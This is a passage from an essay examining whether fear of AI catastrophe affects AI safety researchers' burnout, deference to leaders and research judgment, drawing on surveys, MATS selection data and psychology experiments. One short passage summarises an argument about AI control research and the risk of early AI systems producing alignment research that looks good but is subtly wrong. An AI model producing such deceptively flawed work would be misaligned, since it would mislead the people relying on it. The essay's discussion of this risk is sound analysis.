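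*Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students* (2025) found much worse mental health. Of about 1,200 students, 57% scored above the cutoff for moderate-to-severe depression, and 34% did so for anxiety. So whether people in AI safety look worse off than academics depends a lot on which academics they are compared with.

Ticking "anxiety or worry" is also a much lower bar than passing a threshold on a clinical questionnaire. Comparing clinical measures would be fairer, and Greenberg's respondents might do better on those, since very few of them seemed to have a disorder. But this is only a suspicion, because he didn't give the exact share in the interview.

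The figures on leaving are more comparable. Research Professional News' *Nearly half of UK charity-funded researchers have considered leaving field* describes a 2020 survey of 523 early-career medical researchers. Around 45% had considered leaving research since March 2020, the same percentage as in Greenberg's survey. Their main reason was worry about future funding, followed by a lack of career prospects. The match is partly luck, because the medical researchers were answering during the pandemic and Greenberg's question also counted people who had only thought about cutting back. Even so, nearly half of a group of researchers can consider quitting for reasons other than fear of AI.

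Another forum commenter, whom Bene quotes, argued that academia is notorious for bad pay, too many PhDs and no job security, while AI safety is well funded and lacks these problems. If people in AI safety are just as distressed as academics, the commenter reasoned, something else must be distressing them, most obviously the risk of catastrophe.

That would be a good argument if AI safety jobs were secure, but Bene replied that many aren't, and that postdocs at least tend to have funding that lasts for years rather than months. Bene conceded that some fellowships pay well, and that none of this shows that catastrophic risk contributes little to distress. This seems right. The comparison with postdocs makes high distress weaker evidence that dread has a special effect, but dread could still be adding to the distress that insecure jobs cause.

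A psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety disagrees that their problems are ordinary, and in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* describes patterns that are highly specific to this group and go beyond a sense of doom. Both views could be correct, since a safety researcher worried about a new model might lose as much sleep as a PhD student worried about her thesis committee.

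### Telling the explanations apart

Supervision and working conditions seem to matter a lot in academia. Naumann and colleagues measured burnout with a standard questionnaire rather than a tick-box like Greenberg's. Doctoral researchers who were more satisfied with their supervision, holidays and work-life balance had lower burnout scores, and those doing an individual doctorate had higher scores than those in a structured programme. A model that combined factors like these with gender, diagnoses and confidence in one's own abilities accounted for about half of the variation in burnout.

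*Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems* likewise found that longer hours and worse relationships with supervisors were associated with more depression and anxiety. Some of the causation could run the other way, since a burned-out student may come to dislike a good supervisor. The Berlin researchers also answered during a lockdown. But if ordinary working conditions account for even a quarter of the variation in burnout in AI safety, a study of motives that ignored them could easily mistake the effect of a bad contract for the effect of fear.

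Dread and job insecurity may also make each other worse. If concrete work keeps a frightened researcher calm, a gap between grants takes away both her salary and her main way of coping. A researcher motivated by curiosity might be bored and short of money in the same position but sleep fairly well. In that case, critics would be right that frightened people burn out more, but longer contracts would still be a better remedy than turning them away.

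A funder could test whether insecure funding contributes to burnout. Suppose it has 200 good applicants for six-month grants and enough money to give half of them two years. It could choose that half by lottery, record everyone's fear of AI at the start, and measure burnout with a validated questionnaire after a year. If the longer grants reduced burnout, insecure funding would be part of the cause. But 200 people might be too few to show whether the longer grants helped the most frightened people more than the others.

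## Deference to prominent figures

Ines, the invented researcher who spent nine years on her first mentor's agenda, may never have burned out. Critics of fear as a motive would still worry about someone like her, because they think frightened people defer to others instead of thinking for themselves.

Ines is deferring to her mentor if she thinks the agenda is promising because her mentor says so, hasn't assessed the reasons herself, and would not have been persuaded by the same claim from an unknown PhD student.

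Reasonable trust in an expert can look the same from the outside. Suppose Ines asks a statistician how many runs an experiment needs and uses the answer without following the derivation. She hasn't assessed the reasons here either, but she has grounds to trust the statistician, whose last ten answers held up. Nobody could do research without this kind of trust. It's much harder to justify trusting someone about whether AI will kill everyone, because nobody has a track record on that.

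A student who takes up interpretability because everyone in her office works on it is imitating them, and she may have no opinion on whether it's the best approach. Another person might read Yudkowsky's arguments, try hard to refute them, and end up as pessimistic as he is. She would have reached that view independently, but on an opinion survey she would get the same score as someone who copied Yudkowsky's estimate after seeing it online.

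### From dread to deference

The argument about fear is that people who join AI safety out of dread defer more than people who join for other reasons, because dread makes people anxious, and anxious people lean more on advice and are worse at telling good advice from bad.

Nobody seems to have tested this conclusion on AI safety researchers. Experiments do support the claim about anxious people, but they involved brief anxiety and small decisions. People who feel dread are anxious almost by definition, but those who join the field frightened may be calm two years later. This change matters less for deference than for burnout, because by then they may already have chosen a mentor and a set of beliefs.

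### Eight experiments on advice

The main evidence about anxiety comes from *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012). The doctoral dissertation *Worry at Work* (Brooks, 2013) gives the details of all eight experiments.

In the first, 102 students guessed the weights of three strangers from photographs, with a $1 bonus for each guess within ten pounds. About half then watched a film clip of a climbing accident, and the rest watched a clip of fish on the Great Barrier Reef. Before guessing again, they could ask to see another participant's estimates. Of the students who had watched the accident, 90% asked, compared with 72% of the others.

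The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the advice. If someone guesses 150 pounds, sees an estimate of 170 and changes the guess to 160, the weight of advice is (160 − 150) / (170 − 150) = 0.5. The score is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who copies it.

The table's last column gives partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation in the outcome that is associated with people's emotional condition, once the experiment's other factors are set aside. Psychologists usually call 0.14 a large effect.

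| Experiment | People | Task | Anxious compared with neutral participants | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | Guessing strangers' weights | Weight of advice 0.55 against 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 127 | Guessing strangers' weights | Anxious people used advice more, angry people less | 0.24 (all three groups) |
| 3 | 79 | Solving a maths problem | 68% against 41% took the advice | 0.07 (calculated from the percentages) |
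| 4 | 122 | Guessing the money in jars | Weight of advice 0.61 against 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 5a | 103 | Rating other people's guesses | Average rating 5.42 against 4.66 out of 7 | 0.14 |
| 5b | 189 | Guessing the money in jars | Anxious people used good and bad advice more | 0.24 |
| 5c | 118 | Guessing the money in jars | Anxious people used advice more, whatever the adviser's record | 0.21 |
| 6 | 139 | Guessing the money in jars | Weight of advice 0.60 against 0.24 | 0.21 |

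Anger had the opposite effect to anxiety, so not every bad mood makes people more likely to take advice. The researchers think anxious people rely on advice more because anxiety lowers their self-confidence. In the fourth experiment, lower confidence accounted for their greater use of advice. Anxious people also did worse on a test of attention, but that didn't explain the effect.

The evidence that anxious people are worse at sorting good advice from bad is weaker. The difference was big in Experiment 5a, where calm people rated sensible estimates 5.44 on average and wild ones 3.86, while anxious people rated them 5.56 and 5.29. But three other experiments measured whether people used the advice, which is closer to deference than rating it is. In two of them, the evidence that anxiety made people less sensitive to the quality of the advice or the adviser's conflict of interest narrowly missed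 statistical significance (p = 0.08 in 5b and just under 0.07 in 6).

The calm people also may not have used advice better. When two people are equally well informed, each should give the other's estimate a weight of about 0.5. The advice in the first experiment was good, and the anxious students gave it a weight of 0.55, which was closer to 0.5 than the weight the calm students gave it.

In Experiment 5c, some participants heard that their adviser's earlier estimates had been within 25 cents of the true amount half the time. Guesses in a pilot study had a standard deviation of about $3.80, so such an adviser would be extremely accurate. Anxious participants gave this adviser's estimates a weight of 0.60, which looks more sensible than the 0.11 that calm participants gave them.

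People generally make too little use of advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser seemed poor, 37% when the adviser was described neutrally and 48% when the adviser seemed good. A little anxiety might therefore correct people's usual bias towards their own opinions. That would help newcomers with sensible advisers but hurt those whose advisers are overconfident.

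### Do the results hold up?

Harvard found that Francesca Gino committed research misconduct in other papers, though she denies doing so. Nobody seems to have published an audit of the data behind these eight experiments, and one may no longer be possible.

Many Co-Authors is a website where Gino's collaborators report what they know about the data in their joint papers. Brooks and Schweitzer both say there that Gino was involved in collecting the data for experiments 1, 2, 3, 5b and 6, and that they don't know whether she was involved in the other three. Neither has the data needed to reproduce any of the results. Brooks reports that she once had the raw data for 5c but no longer does.

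That doesn't show anything is wrong with this paper, but its large effects are a reason for caution. In the fourth experiment, people who had written briefly about a time they felt very anxious gave advice 25 percentage points more weight than people who had described a normal evening. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, the gap between seemingly good and seemingly poor advisers was only 16 points. It would be surprising if recalling an anxious moment mattered more than how good the adviser seemed.

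In the third experiment, Brooks writes that the anxious group was less confident but reports a higher average confidence score for it (3.62 against 3.00). This may be a typo or a reversed scale, but it's hard to tell without the data.

Other work gives the basic finding some support. *Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking* (2015) used film clips to make some of 127 students anxious and had all of them estimate the number of coins in a glass. The anxious students took more advice than the calm ones. Both groups took more advice from kinder advisers. The experiment didn't vary the quality of the advice.

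In a laboratory experiment on forecasting, anxious people relied more on advice in all conditions. They could tell good advice from bad when the numbers they were forecasting varied around a constant average, but not when the numbers drifted or jumped. Predicting AI progress is more like the drifting case, which suggests that frightened newcomers may have some trouble telling good advice from bad.

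PsyPost's *Individuals with anxiety have trouble learning from exploitative partners in trust scenarios* offers some indirect support too, describing a 2020 study in which anxious people had difficulty learning whom not to trust. The claim that brief anxiety makes people rely on advice looks fairly plausible even without Gino's data, but the claim that it makes them worse at judging the advice is weaker.

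### A film clip and a career

Applying these experiments to AI safety requires a few more assumptions. The participants were anxious for minutes and had no reason to care much about a jar of coins, while someone choosing a research career may be anxious for months and care a great deal.

A lasting tendency to worry may also have a different effect from a passing fright. In its second experiment, *Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking* compared 120 students who scored high or low on a questionnaire about general anxiety. The two groups took about the same amount of advice, though with roughly 60 people in each, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on advice, reports that people low in neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, are more inclined to seek advice. If so, people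 who are prone to worry might ask for less advice.

This matters because worriers seem to be common in the field. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, scored higher on neuroticism than the general population. People who joined out of fear because they worry about most things may be no more deferential than their colleagues. The experiments apply better to someone who is normally calm but was recently frightened.

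Another difference is that the film clip had nothing to do with the decision, while in AI safety the fear and the advice are usually about the same thing. Brooks told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, that unrelated anxiety was "a very clean way" to study the effect. She and Schweitzer said anxiety about the decision itself would be more complicated and invasive to study.

Fear could make people either more or less deferential to prominent figures. A man who finds a lump on his neck may do whatever the first doctor tells him, or he may read forty papers and get two more opinions. Brooks cites earlier research in which a small amount of anxiety made people prepare more thoroughly.

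Deference may also come from being new to the field rather than from fear. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that people ignore advice when they are confident in their own first answer and don't much trust the advice. Newcomers to AI safety, whether they joined out of curiosity or fear, usually have little confidence and a lot of respect for the people giving talks.

Researchers could separate the effect of fear from the effect of being new by showing newcomers the same argument under either a famous name or an unknown one, and checking whether the name influences frightened newcomers more than calm ones. If the famous name shifted frightened people's views by half a standard deviation and calm people's not at all, the experiment would need about 500 people, half of them frightened, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

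### Yudkowsky's forecasts

The best-known complaint about deference in the field is Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. By the time Garfinkel wrote it, Eliezer Yudkowsky had begun saying publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel accepts that people who don't know much about AI should give some weight to the views of someone who has thought about it for years, but argues that they shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on AI risk.

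Garfinkel's case rests on Yudkowsky's old forecasts. In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers with little computing power making a sudden leap. Huge amounts of computing power and data have turned out to be central to AI progress, which fits Hanson's side of the debate better.

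These examples are cherry-picked, as Garfinkel says, and a complete list would make Yudkowsky look better. Garfinkel also gave roughly even odds that he would later want to correct something in the essay. After a long discussion in the comments, he wrote that if he rewrote the essay, he would need to either defend his general conclusion about deferring to Yudkowsky more fully or remove it.

Some people who replied agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but disagreed about how to respond. One argued that deference is mostly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, so originality matters more than accurate percentages. Another suggested adjusting for the overconfidence but still giving Yudkowsky's worldview a lot of weight. A newcomer who follows the first suggestion will end up reading and assessing the arguments, which is no longer deference. That suggestion doesn't help a frightened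 newcomer who adopts the near-certainty of doom and skips the arguments.

Garfinkel also mentions "deference cascades". Suppose a student asks five colleagues how likely a catastrophe is, and they all say it's very likely. She'll probably feel that she has heard five opinions, but she has heard only one if three of the colleagues got theirs from Yudkowsky and the other two got theirs from those three. Garfinkel had worrying anecdotes about newcomers but didn't count how often this happens, and he didn't compare people who joined out of fear with anyone else.

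### A small field

The field's social structure would make such cascades easy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who share funders, offices and often homes. One funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, and is also Transformer's main funder. Alex Altair, who was vetting applicants for a new research team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet".

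The article's most specific accusation is about interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in one branch of it misguided and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, many people chose their research topic because a few prominent figures favored it.

But they may have had more ordinary reasons. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who both study language models, joked in a 2024 paper that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza." A student who picks a topic because it comes with a grant may not believe anything the funder says about its importance. Calm, ambitious people have at least as much reason to choose a topic for its funding as frightened people do.

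Urgency might increase deference even in people who feel no fear. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there's no time to write papers. If enough people skip outside review, newcomers have less criticism to read and more reason to rely on reputation. The article doesn't show that this has happened, but this explanation seems at least as plausible as the idea that anxiety makes people more deferential.

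### Does selection reward agreement?

People in a field can also end up agreeing because its gatekeepers turn away those who disagree. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* contains some evidence of this. Applicants for the summer 2026 fellowship put a list of AI risks in order, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. The share of applicants whom mentors ranked rose with each fifth of scores, from 3.8% in the lowest to 5.3%, 8.4%, 10.5% and then 15.1% in the highest.

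The score is a weak predictor of which applicants mentors rank, despite the fourfold gap. If one ranked and one unranked applicant are picked at random, the ranked applicant has the higher score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless score. Even among applicants with scores in the top fifth, mentors left 85% unranked.

Most of the gap also arose before mentor review, because low scorers were less likely to get that far. So the figures don't show that mentors rejected people for disagreeing with them. Low scorers may have been weaker applicants in other ways.

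MATS collected the score because it cares whether applicants work on AI safety "for the right reasons". But an applicant could get a high score either by thinking carefully about the risks or by remembering the order from a course. How many kinds of earlier AI safety involvement an applicant listed predicted almost nothing, which is some evidence that MATS wasn't simply rewarding insiders.

If selection does favour agreement, researchers who study only fellows might attribute the fellows' similar views to fear, when the actual cause was that the application process rejected dissenters, whether they were frightened or curious.

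### Does knowledge produce agreement?

People may also agree because they have read the same arguments and found them convincing. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that the least worried were the least familiar with AI safety concepts. One of these concepts was scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Among experts who knew it fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

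The correlations were weak, though. The strongest in this part of the survey was −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Familiarity had almost no relationship with whether experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents also rated their own familiarity. Only about 10% of the people invited took part, and around ten of the respondents were safety researchers.

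It's also unclear whether the worry or the knowledge of these concepts came first. A worried person has more reason to look up the concepts, and someone who spends time with worried people may pick up both the vocabulary and the worry. Knowing what scalable oversight means doesn't show that a person has assessed the arguments.

Field also gave each participant one of four short passages to read, including one by Stuart Russell about the dangers of advanced AI. Participants liked Russell's best, but none of the passages clearly changed their views. So if knowledge does produce agreement, it probably takes more than one good article.

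### Researchers who disagree

The roughly 125 alignment researchers in the AE Studio survey generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. About two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development, and the sample included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. These results suggest that the field isn't full of frightened people who defer to their leaders, since most researchers would then presumably think the leaders had things under control.

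More telling evidence is that the respondents misjudged each other's views. They generally didn't expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues did. If they had adopted what they took to be the prevailing view, they would have forecast an earlier arrival. AI has advanced so much since 2024 that the forecasts are out of date, but they still show people holding a view they thought was unpopular.

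The respondents were much better at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising, so they may defer more about what to work on than about when AI will arrive, or they may just talk about research more. AE Studio has published the anonymised data, so someone could check whether the more neurotic respondents had opinions closer to those they attributed to their colleagues. Neuroticism is the nearest thing to dread that the survey measured, though the two aren't the same.

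The respondents volunteered by answering forum posts, and people with unusual opinions may be more likely to do that. AE Studio also favours neglected approaches to alignment, so it has an interest in finding that the field needs more of them.

Some frightened people do think for themselves. Bengio, for example, started a non-profit around his own research idea. But Schweitzer told Knowledge at Wharton that very self-confident people can overcome the effects of anxiety on how they take advice, and few newcomers have as much reason to be confident as Bengio.

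A student who disagrees with the leading AI companies may still be deferring to someone else. Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic than the companies are, and a student who rejects OpenAI's safety plans because he does is deferring just as much as one who accepts them because OpenAI employs famous researchers. The student may also be both angry at the companies and afraid of what they're building. In the second advice experiment, angry people took less advice than calm people, but none of the eight experiments tested people who were angry and anxious at once.

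## Research judgment

Someone who defers to nobody can still spend two years on a question that wasn't worth asking. That would be a failure of research judgment, which researchers often call "research taste".

Research judgment is different from technical skill, and a weaker engineer can have more of it. For example, a researcher might get a complicated training run working in an afternoon but never ask what she would do differently if the result came out the other way. Her colleague, who writes slow, ugly code, might notice in his first week that the effect they're studying disappears when someone rewords the prompt, and talk her out of the project.

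### Measuring judgment

The most detailed numbers come from May 2026 analyses of MATS's selection data. The analyses have no named author, and MATS doesn't seem to have confirmed publicly that they are its own. They rely on test scores and private ratings that only MATS should have, so they are probably genuine, but outsiders can't check them.

*Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines a standardised coding test. Applicants' scores predicted fairly well whom MATS admitted, but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. *MATS fellow selection* reports the same pattern in three cohorts. This may be partly because few weak coders got in, so the fellows' scores varied little. Still, the results suggest that among people who already code well, the better coders don't impress mentors more.

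MATS also tried to test judgment directly by requiring some applicants for the summer 2026 cohort to evaluate a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 393 applicants took the test, and that mentors ranked 47% of those who scored in the top tier and 12% of those who scored in the lowest. The scores barely correlated (0.03) with a composite of the applicants' research, technical and soft skills, but they predicted mentors' choices about as well as the composite did.

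So the test probably measures something that a CV doesn't show. Mentors may have seen the scores, though, and ranked people highly because of them. The 393 also included 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI on the test. They scored about as well as the top tier, but mentors ranked only three of them.

MATS could use this test to check, with fairly little effort, whether frightened people have worse judgment. If it asked everyone who took the test how often they had felt afraid of AI in the past month, 393 people would give it about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14. The applicants would already have passed two rounds of screening, but they would still be a much broader group than the fellows.

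Publications are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret. In *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 26 of the 42 alumni listed under one older cohort had published something after about two years, compared with 12 of 87 from a more recent cohort after about six months. In the two cohorts where reviewers scored applicants' earlier publication records, that score was the best single predictor of whether they published again. A paper count therefore partly measures how much time someone has had and whether they were already in the habit of publishing. It can also penalise good judgment, since a researcher who drops a bad project won't have a paper from it.

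Research plans may be more informative, because they show which question someone chose, before luck and coding ability affected the result. MATS had alumni grade the plans from its winter 2023–24 programme, and the median score was 76 out of 100. But a grader can only guess whether a plan will prove to be a good idea.

Waiting a few years helps with that. LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) includes an exercise by an anonymous senior safety researcher, who listed people they had met before 2021, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking up what the person had done since. Sixty of the people listed were junior and already motivated by AI safety when the researcher met them.

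On average, the ratings rose by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large when most of the scores were between 5 and 8. If the changes followed a bell curve, almost half of these people's ratings changed by more than a point. The two who now looked best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

The senior researcher didn't take the numbers too seriously, because the first ratings were guesses made years later, and knowing how someone's career went could easily distort the memory of a first meeting. Looking people up also measures visible success, which isn't quite the same as research judgment. Even so, the exercise is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have noticed in casual conversation that frightened newcomers make bad researchers.

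### Motivation and mentors' ratings

Mentors see much more of a fellow's judgment than an interviewer does. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how well MATS could have predicted mentors' ratings from fellows' applications. The predictors included the coding test, education and the number of skills an applicant listed at each level. For the two later cohorts, they also included reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and AI safety motivation.

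The table shows how much of the variation in ratings these features accounted for. A model with many features and few people will seem to explain some of the variation even when the features are random numbers, so the last column corrects for this with the standard formula, 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1). Here R² is the share of variation explained, n is the number of fellows and k is the number of features. The analysis seems to have used five features for the first cohort and nine for the others.

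| Cohort | Fellows | Variation explained | Expected from random numbers | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 8% | 9% | about 0% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

No feature, including AI safety motivation, was a consistently strong predictor across the cohorts. According to the accompanying text, the features explained less than 25% of the variation in every cohort. This contradicts the uncorrected figures of 34% and 26%, but it still seems right that MATS can't predict from an application how much a mentor will like someone's work.

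We can't conclude from the motivation score that fear makes no difference, because the score measures how strongly an applicant seems to care about AI safety, but not why. An applicant who can't sleep because of AI and one who finds the problem beautiful could both get full marks.

Mentors also rated only the people who got in. If reviewers turned away most applicants with low motivation scores, the fellows' scores would be bunched near the top. Suppose motivation correlated at 0.30 with performance among all applicants, and selecting on it halved the spread of motivation scores. The correlation among fellows would fall to about 0.16, which would usually not be statistically significant in a cohort of 67.

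The ratings are another problem. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* lists the four things mentors score: domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. Mentors don't score research judgment directly, although it probably influences most of these marks. Mission alignment is a kind of motivation, so a fellow who talks movingly about extinction might get a higher mark for it. Since a mentor's four marks tend to rise and fall together, that fellow might also get a higher mark for research execution without doing better research.

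### Does fear make people less creative?

The psychological argument against fear is that a threat narrows attention. People worried about a bad outcome consider fewer options and prefer familiar ones, because an unfamiliar idea might go wrong. This would be a serious handicap in a field where nobody knows which approach will work.

The best-known summary of the evidence is Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad's *A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research* (2008), which combined 102 effect sizes. People in a good mood were more creative than people in a neutral one, but the correlation was small (0.15). A randomly chosen cheerful participant would be more creative than a randomly chosen neutral one about 58% of the time. Bad moods in general made almost no difference (−0.03).

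But that average combines moods that affect people differently. Fear and anxiety were associated with lower creativity, while sadness wasn't. The researchers attribute the difference to whether a mood energises people and whether it directs them towards something they want or away from something they dread. Happiness and fear both energise people, but happiness directs them towards a goal, while fear makes them concentrate on avoiding a bad outcome.

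De Dreu and colleagues seem to argue the opposite in other work. The review *The Link Between Creativity, Cognition, and Creative Drives and Underlying Neural Mechanisms* describes their argument that energising moods, including fear, lead to more ideas and more original ones than sadness or relaxation do. Good moods of this kind help people think more flexibly, while bad ones help them persist. *Mood and Creativity* (De Rooij and Jones, 2013) also summarises research in which fear helps people generate ideas through perseverance.

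These findings may be compatible because they involve different comparisons. A frightened person might have fewer good ideas than someone in an ordinary mood but more than someone who is relaxed or sad. Whether fear helps a researcher may therefore depend on the mood she would otherwise be in. It probably hurts her work if she would otherwise be happily absorbed in the problem, but it might help if she would otherwise be too gloomy to work at all.

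PsyPost's *Anxiety boosts idea quantity but hinders creative originality, study suggests* describes research in which anxious people produced more ideas but less original ones. The researchers measured originality by how rarely other participants had the same idea.

As in the advice experiments, most of these moods lasted only minutes. *A Positive Role of Negative Mood on Creativity* is a bit closer to long-lasting dread. It makes a case that the milder, more persistent bad mood that built up during the Covid-19 outbreak can help creativity. In *Individual differences in trait creativity moderate the state-level mood-creativity relationship*, people's ideas tended to be more original when they reported stronger negative mood, although positive mood had a coefficient about three times as large. Both studies are about negative mood in general, and being bored or irritable in lockdown is different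 from fearing extinction.

Other evidence suggests that the amount of pressure matters. A meta-analysis of 76 experiments on stress found that people were more creative than a control group when they expected a little evaluation, and less creative when they expected a lot. *Investigating links between creativity anxiety, creative performance, and state-level anxiety and effort* found that people's anxiety during creative tasks was only inconsistently related to their performance.

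Fear probably makes people a little less original than they would be in a neutral or happy mood. But originality is only part of research judgment. Thinking of fifty uses for a brick doesn't show that someone would notice a flawed control group or give up an idea they had defended in public. These studies therefore give more support to the claim that frightened people choose more conventional questions than to the claim that they read evidence badly.

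Anxiety may still affect how people read evidence about themselves. LawrenceC describes people who gave up on AI safety after one or two programmes rejected them, and others who became too scared to apply for technical research jobs after a single bad conversation with a top researcher at a conference. Reacting this way is an error of judgment, given how noisy first impressions are.

Beth Barnes, who was running an AI evaluations project when LawrenceC's essay came out, had concluded years earlier that she wasn't suited to technical research. She had spent most of a summer internship stuck on what turned out to be a simple bug she had made, and she nearly had a panic attack when a friend gave her a practice coding interview. But she was anxious about her own ability, and someone who is terrified of AI may be confident in theirs.

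### What motivates productive scientists

There is better evidence about working scientists, although it concerns what they want from a job rather than what they fear. *What Makes Them Tick?* (Sauermann and Cohen, 2010) used a US government survey of 1,707 PhD scientists and engineers doing research and development at private companies. In 2001, respondents rated how important seven job features were to them on a four-point scale. In 2003, they reported how many US patent applications had named them as an inventor over the previous five years.

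People who scored one standard deviation higher on the desire for intellectual challenge and independence had 19% more patent applications. Wanting a good salary was nearly as strong a predictor, at 16%. The desire to contribute to society made no detectable difference, but the margin of error runs from about 9% fewer applications to 10% more, so it could have a modest effect in either direction.

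The result about job security is the most relevant to the argument about fear. Among people doing basic or applied research, those who cared more about keeping their jobs applied for fewer patents, by roughly 10% per standard deviation. Sauermann and Cohen suggest that such people may choose safer and less significant projects, or that risk aversion makes them less creative. This fits the idea that threats push people towards familiar answers. But people worried about extinction may have good reason to try the risky projects that people worried about being laid off have good reason to avoid.

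The researchers also checked whether curious people simply worked longer hours. The model predicted 87% more patent applications from someone who worked 59 hours a week than from someone who worked 40, but accounting for hours hardly changed the link between motives and patents. People who wanted a challenge seem to have used their time differently, perhaps by choosing better projects or thinking harder about them. That sounds a lot like research judgment, although the survey couldn't measure it.

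Many of the patent applications came before the survey asked about motives in 2001, so success may also have made some respondents more interested in challenges. Sauermann and Cohen tested for this and found that changes in respondents' motives over the next two years weren't related to their patenting, which is reassuring but not conclusive.

These results favour curiosity, but they don't show that caring about the consequences harms a researcher. People who rated intellectual challenge highly also tended to rate contributing to society highly. The salary result counts against reading the West Point study as proof that career-minded motives spoil good work.

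A commenter in one forum discussion compared two newcomers to AI safety who don't seem good enough yet, one excited about the work and one doing it out of a vague sense of obligation. The commenter thought the excited one might improve over the years and would at least enjoy the work, but worried more about the other, and suspected that creative research needs some enthusiasm. Someone replied that the obligation isn't vague at all to the people who feel it, who believe that the world will burn whatever else they do with their lives and that they aren't good enough to stop it.

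The commenter's argument seems plausible, and Ngo's remark about visceral interest supports it, but neither the commenter nor Ngo gave data. The argument also applies to people who lack enthusiasm, whether or not they are afraid. A frightened person who loves the work passes the commenter's test.

### Interesting problems that don't matter

A company can redirect a curious chemist towards problems that make money. AI safety researchers often have more freedom, especially on an independent grant, and they may meet no objection if they spend three years on a fascinating problem that has no effect on the danger from AI.

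John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a well-known version of this complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). Wentworth compares the field to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argues that newcomers try the hard central problems, get nowhere, and drift towards easier ones where they can see other people making progress. Those people attract attention and recruits, so the easier topics grow. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical grounding of a physics postdoc, who would have a better chance of making progress on the hard problems.

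In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth applies similar reasoning to work on keeping untrustworthy AI systems in check. Wentworth thinks disaster is more likely to come from early AI systems producing alignment research that looks good but is subtly wrong, which people then rely on to build something much more powerful. If so, control researchers could achieve their goals and still leave most of the danger in place. Many people in the field disagree, so it's hard to use a researcher's decision to work on control as evidence of bad judgment.

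Wentworth's argument is about the wish to make progress more than curiosity. That wish draws people to easier problems instead of more important ones, and a frightened person may feel it more strongly than a curious one. Someone who thinks there are three years left has an obvious reason to choose a project that will work soon, while someone who loves the problem may be content to stay confused about it for a decade.

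The objection applies better to people who would want to work on the same problems even if AI were harmless. A mathematician who enjoys proving theorems about idealised agents may at first produce results that help explain real systems. If AI development then makes her assumptions irrelevant, she'll enjoy the work just as much, so her interest won't give her a reason to stop. Someone who is afraid of AI has a reason to keep asking whether the work still helps.

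People who recruit researchers disagree about how much concern about extinction matters. In a forum discussion about MATS, one participant felt very pessimistic about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about extinction. A MATS mentor replied that such concern wasn't a good criterion for choosing technical researchers, and preferred people who want to understand very deeply how intelligence works. The mentor thought caring about extinction can sometimes indicate that wish, but that people shouldn't confuse the two.

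The same mentor had walked around a MATS poster session and thought most of the projects looked fairly shallow. The mentor mainly blamed incentives. Even if mentors want fellows to spend three months thinking, the fellows' careers benefit more from a project they can show to an employer. The mentor had therefore started choosing people who would be happy to think without producing anything. If that diagnosis is right, the streetlight problem would affect frightened and curious fellows alike, and longer funding might help more than recruiting people with different motives.

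### Curiosity and something to protect

Eliezer Yudkowsky has written influential essays that seem to support both sides. *Twelve Virtues of Rationality* (2006) puts curiosity first and ranks an itch to know above a solemn commitment to seeking the truth. If a person thinks they already have the answer, or doesn't want to find out, their questions won't lead anywhere.

In *Something to Protect* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people develop their reasoning properly only when something matters to them more than being a good reasoner. He borrows the theme from Japanese fiction, in which heroes become powerful because there is someone they want to protect. Humans have always been curious, he points out, but a campfire story satisfies curiosity too. He says people took up experiments because the resulting beliefs were more useful.

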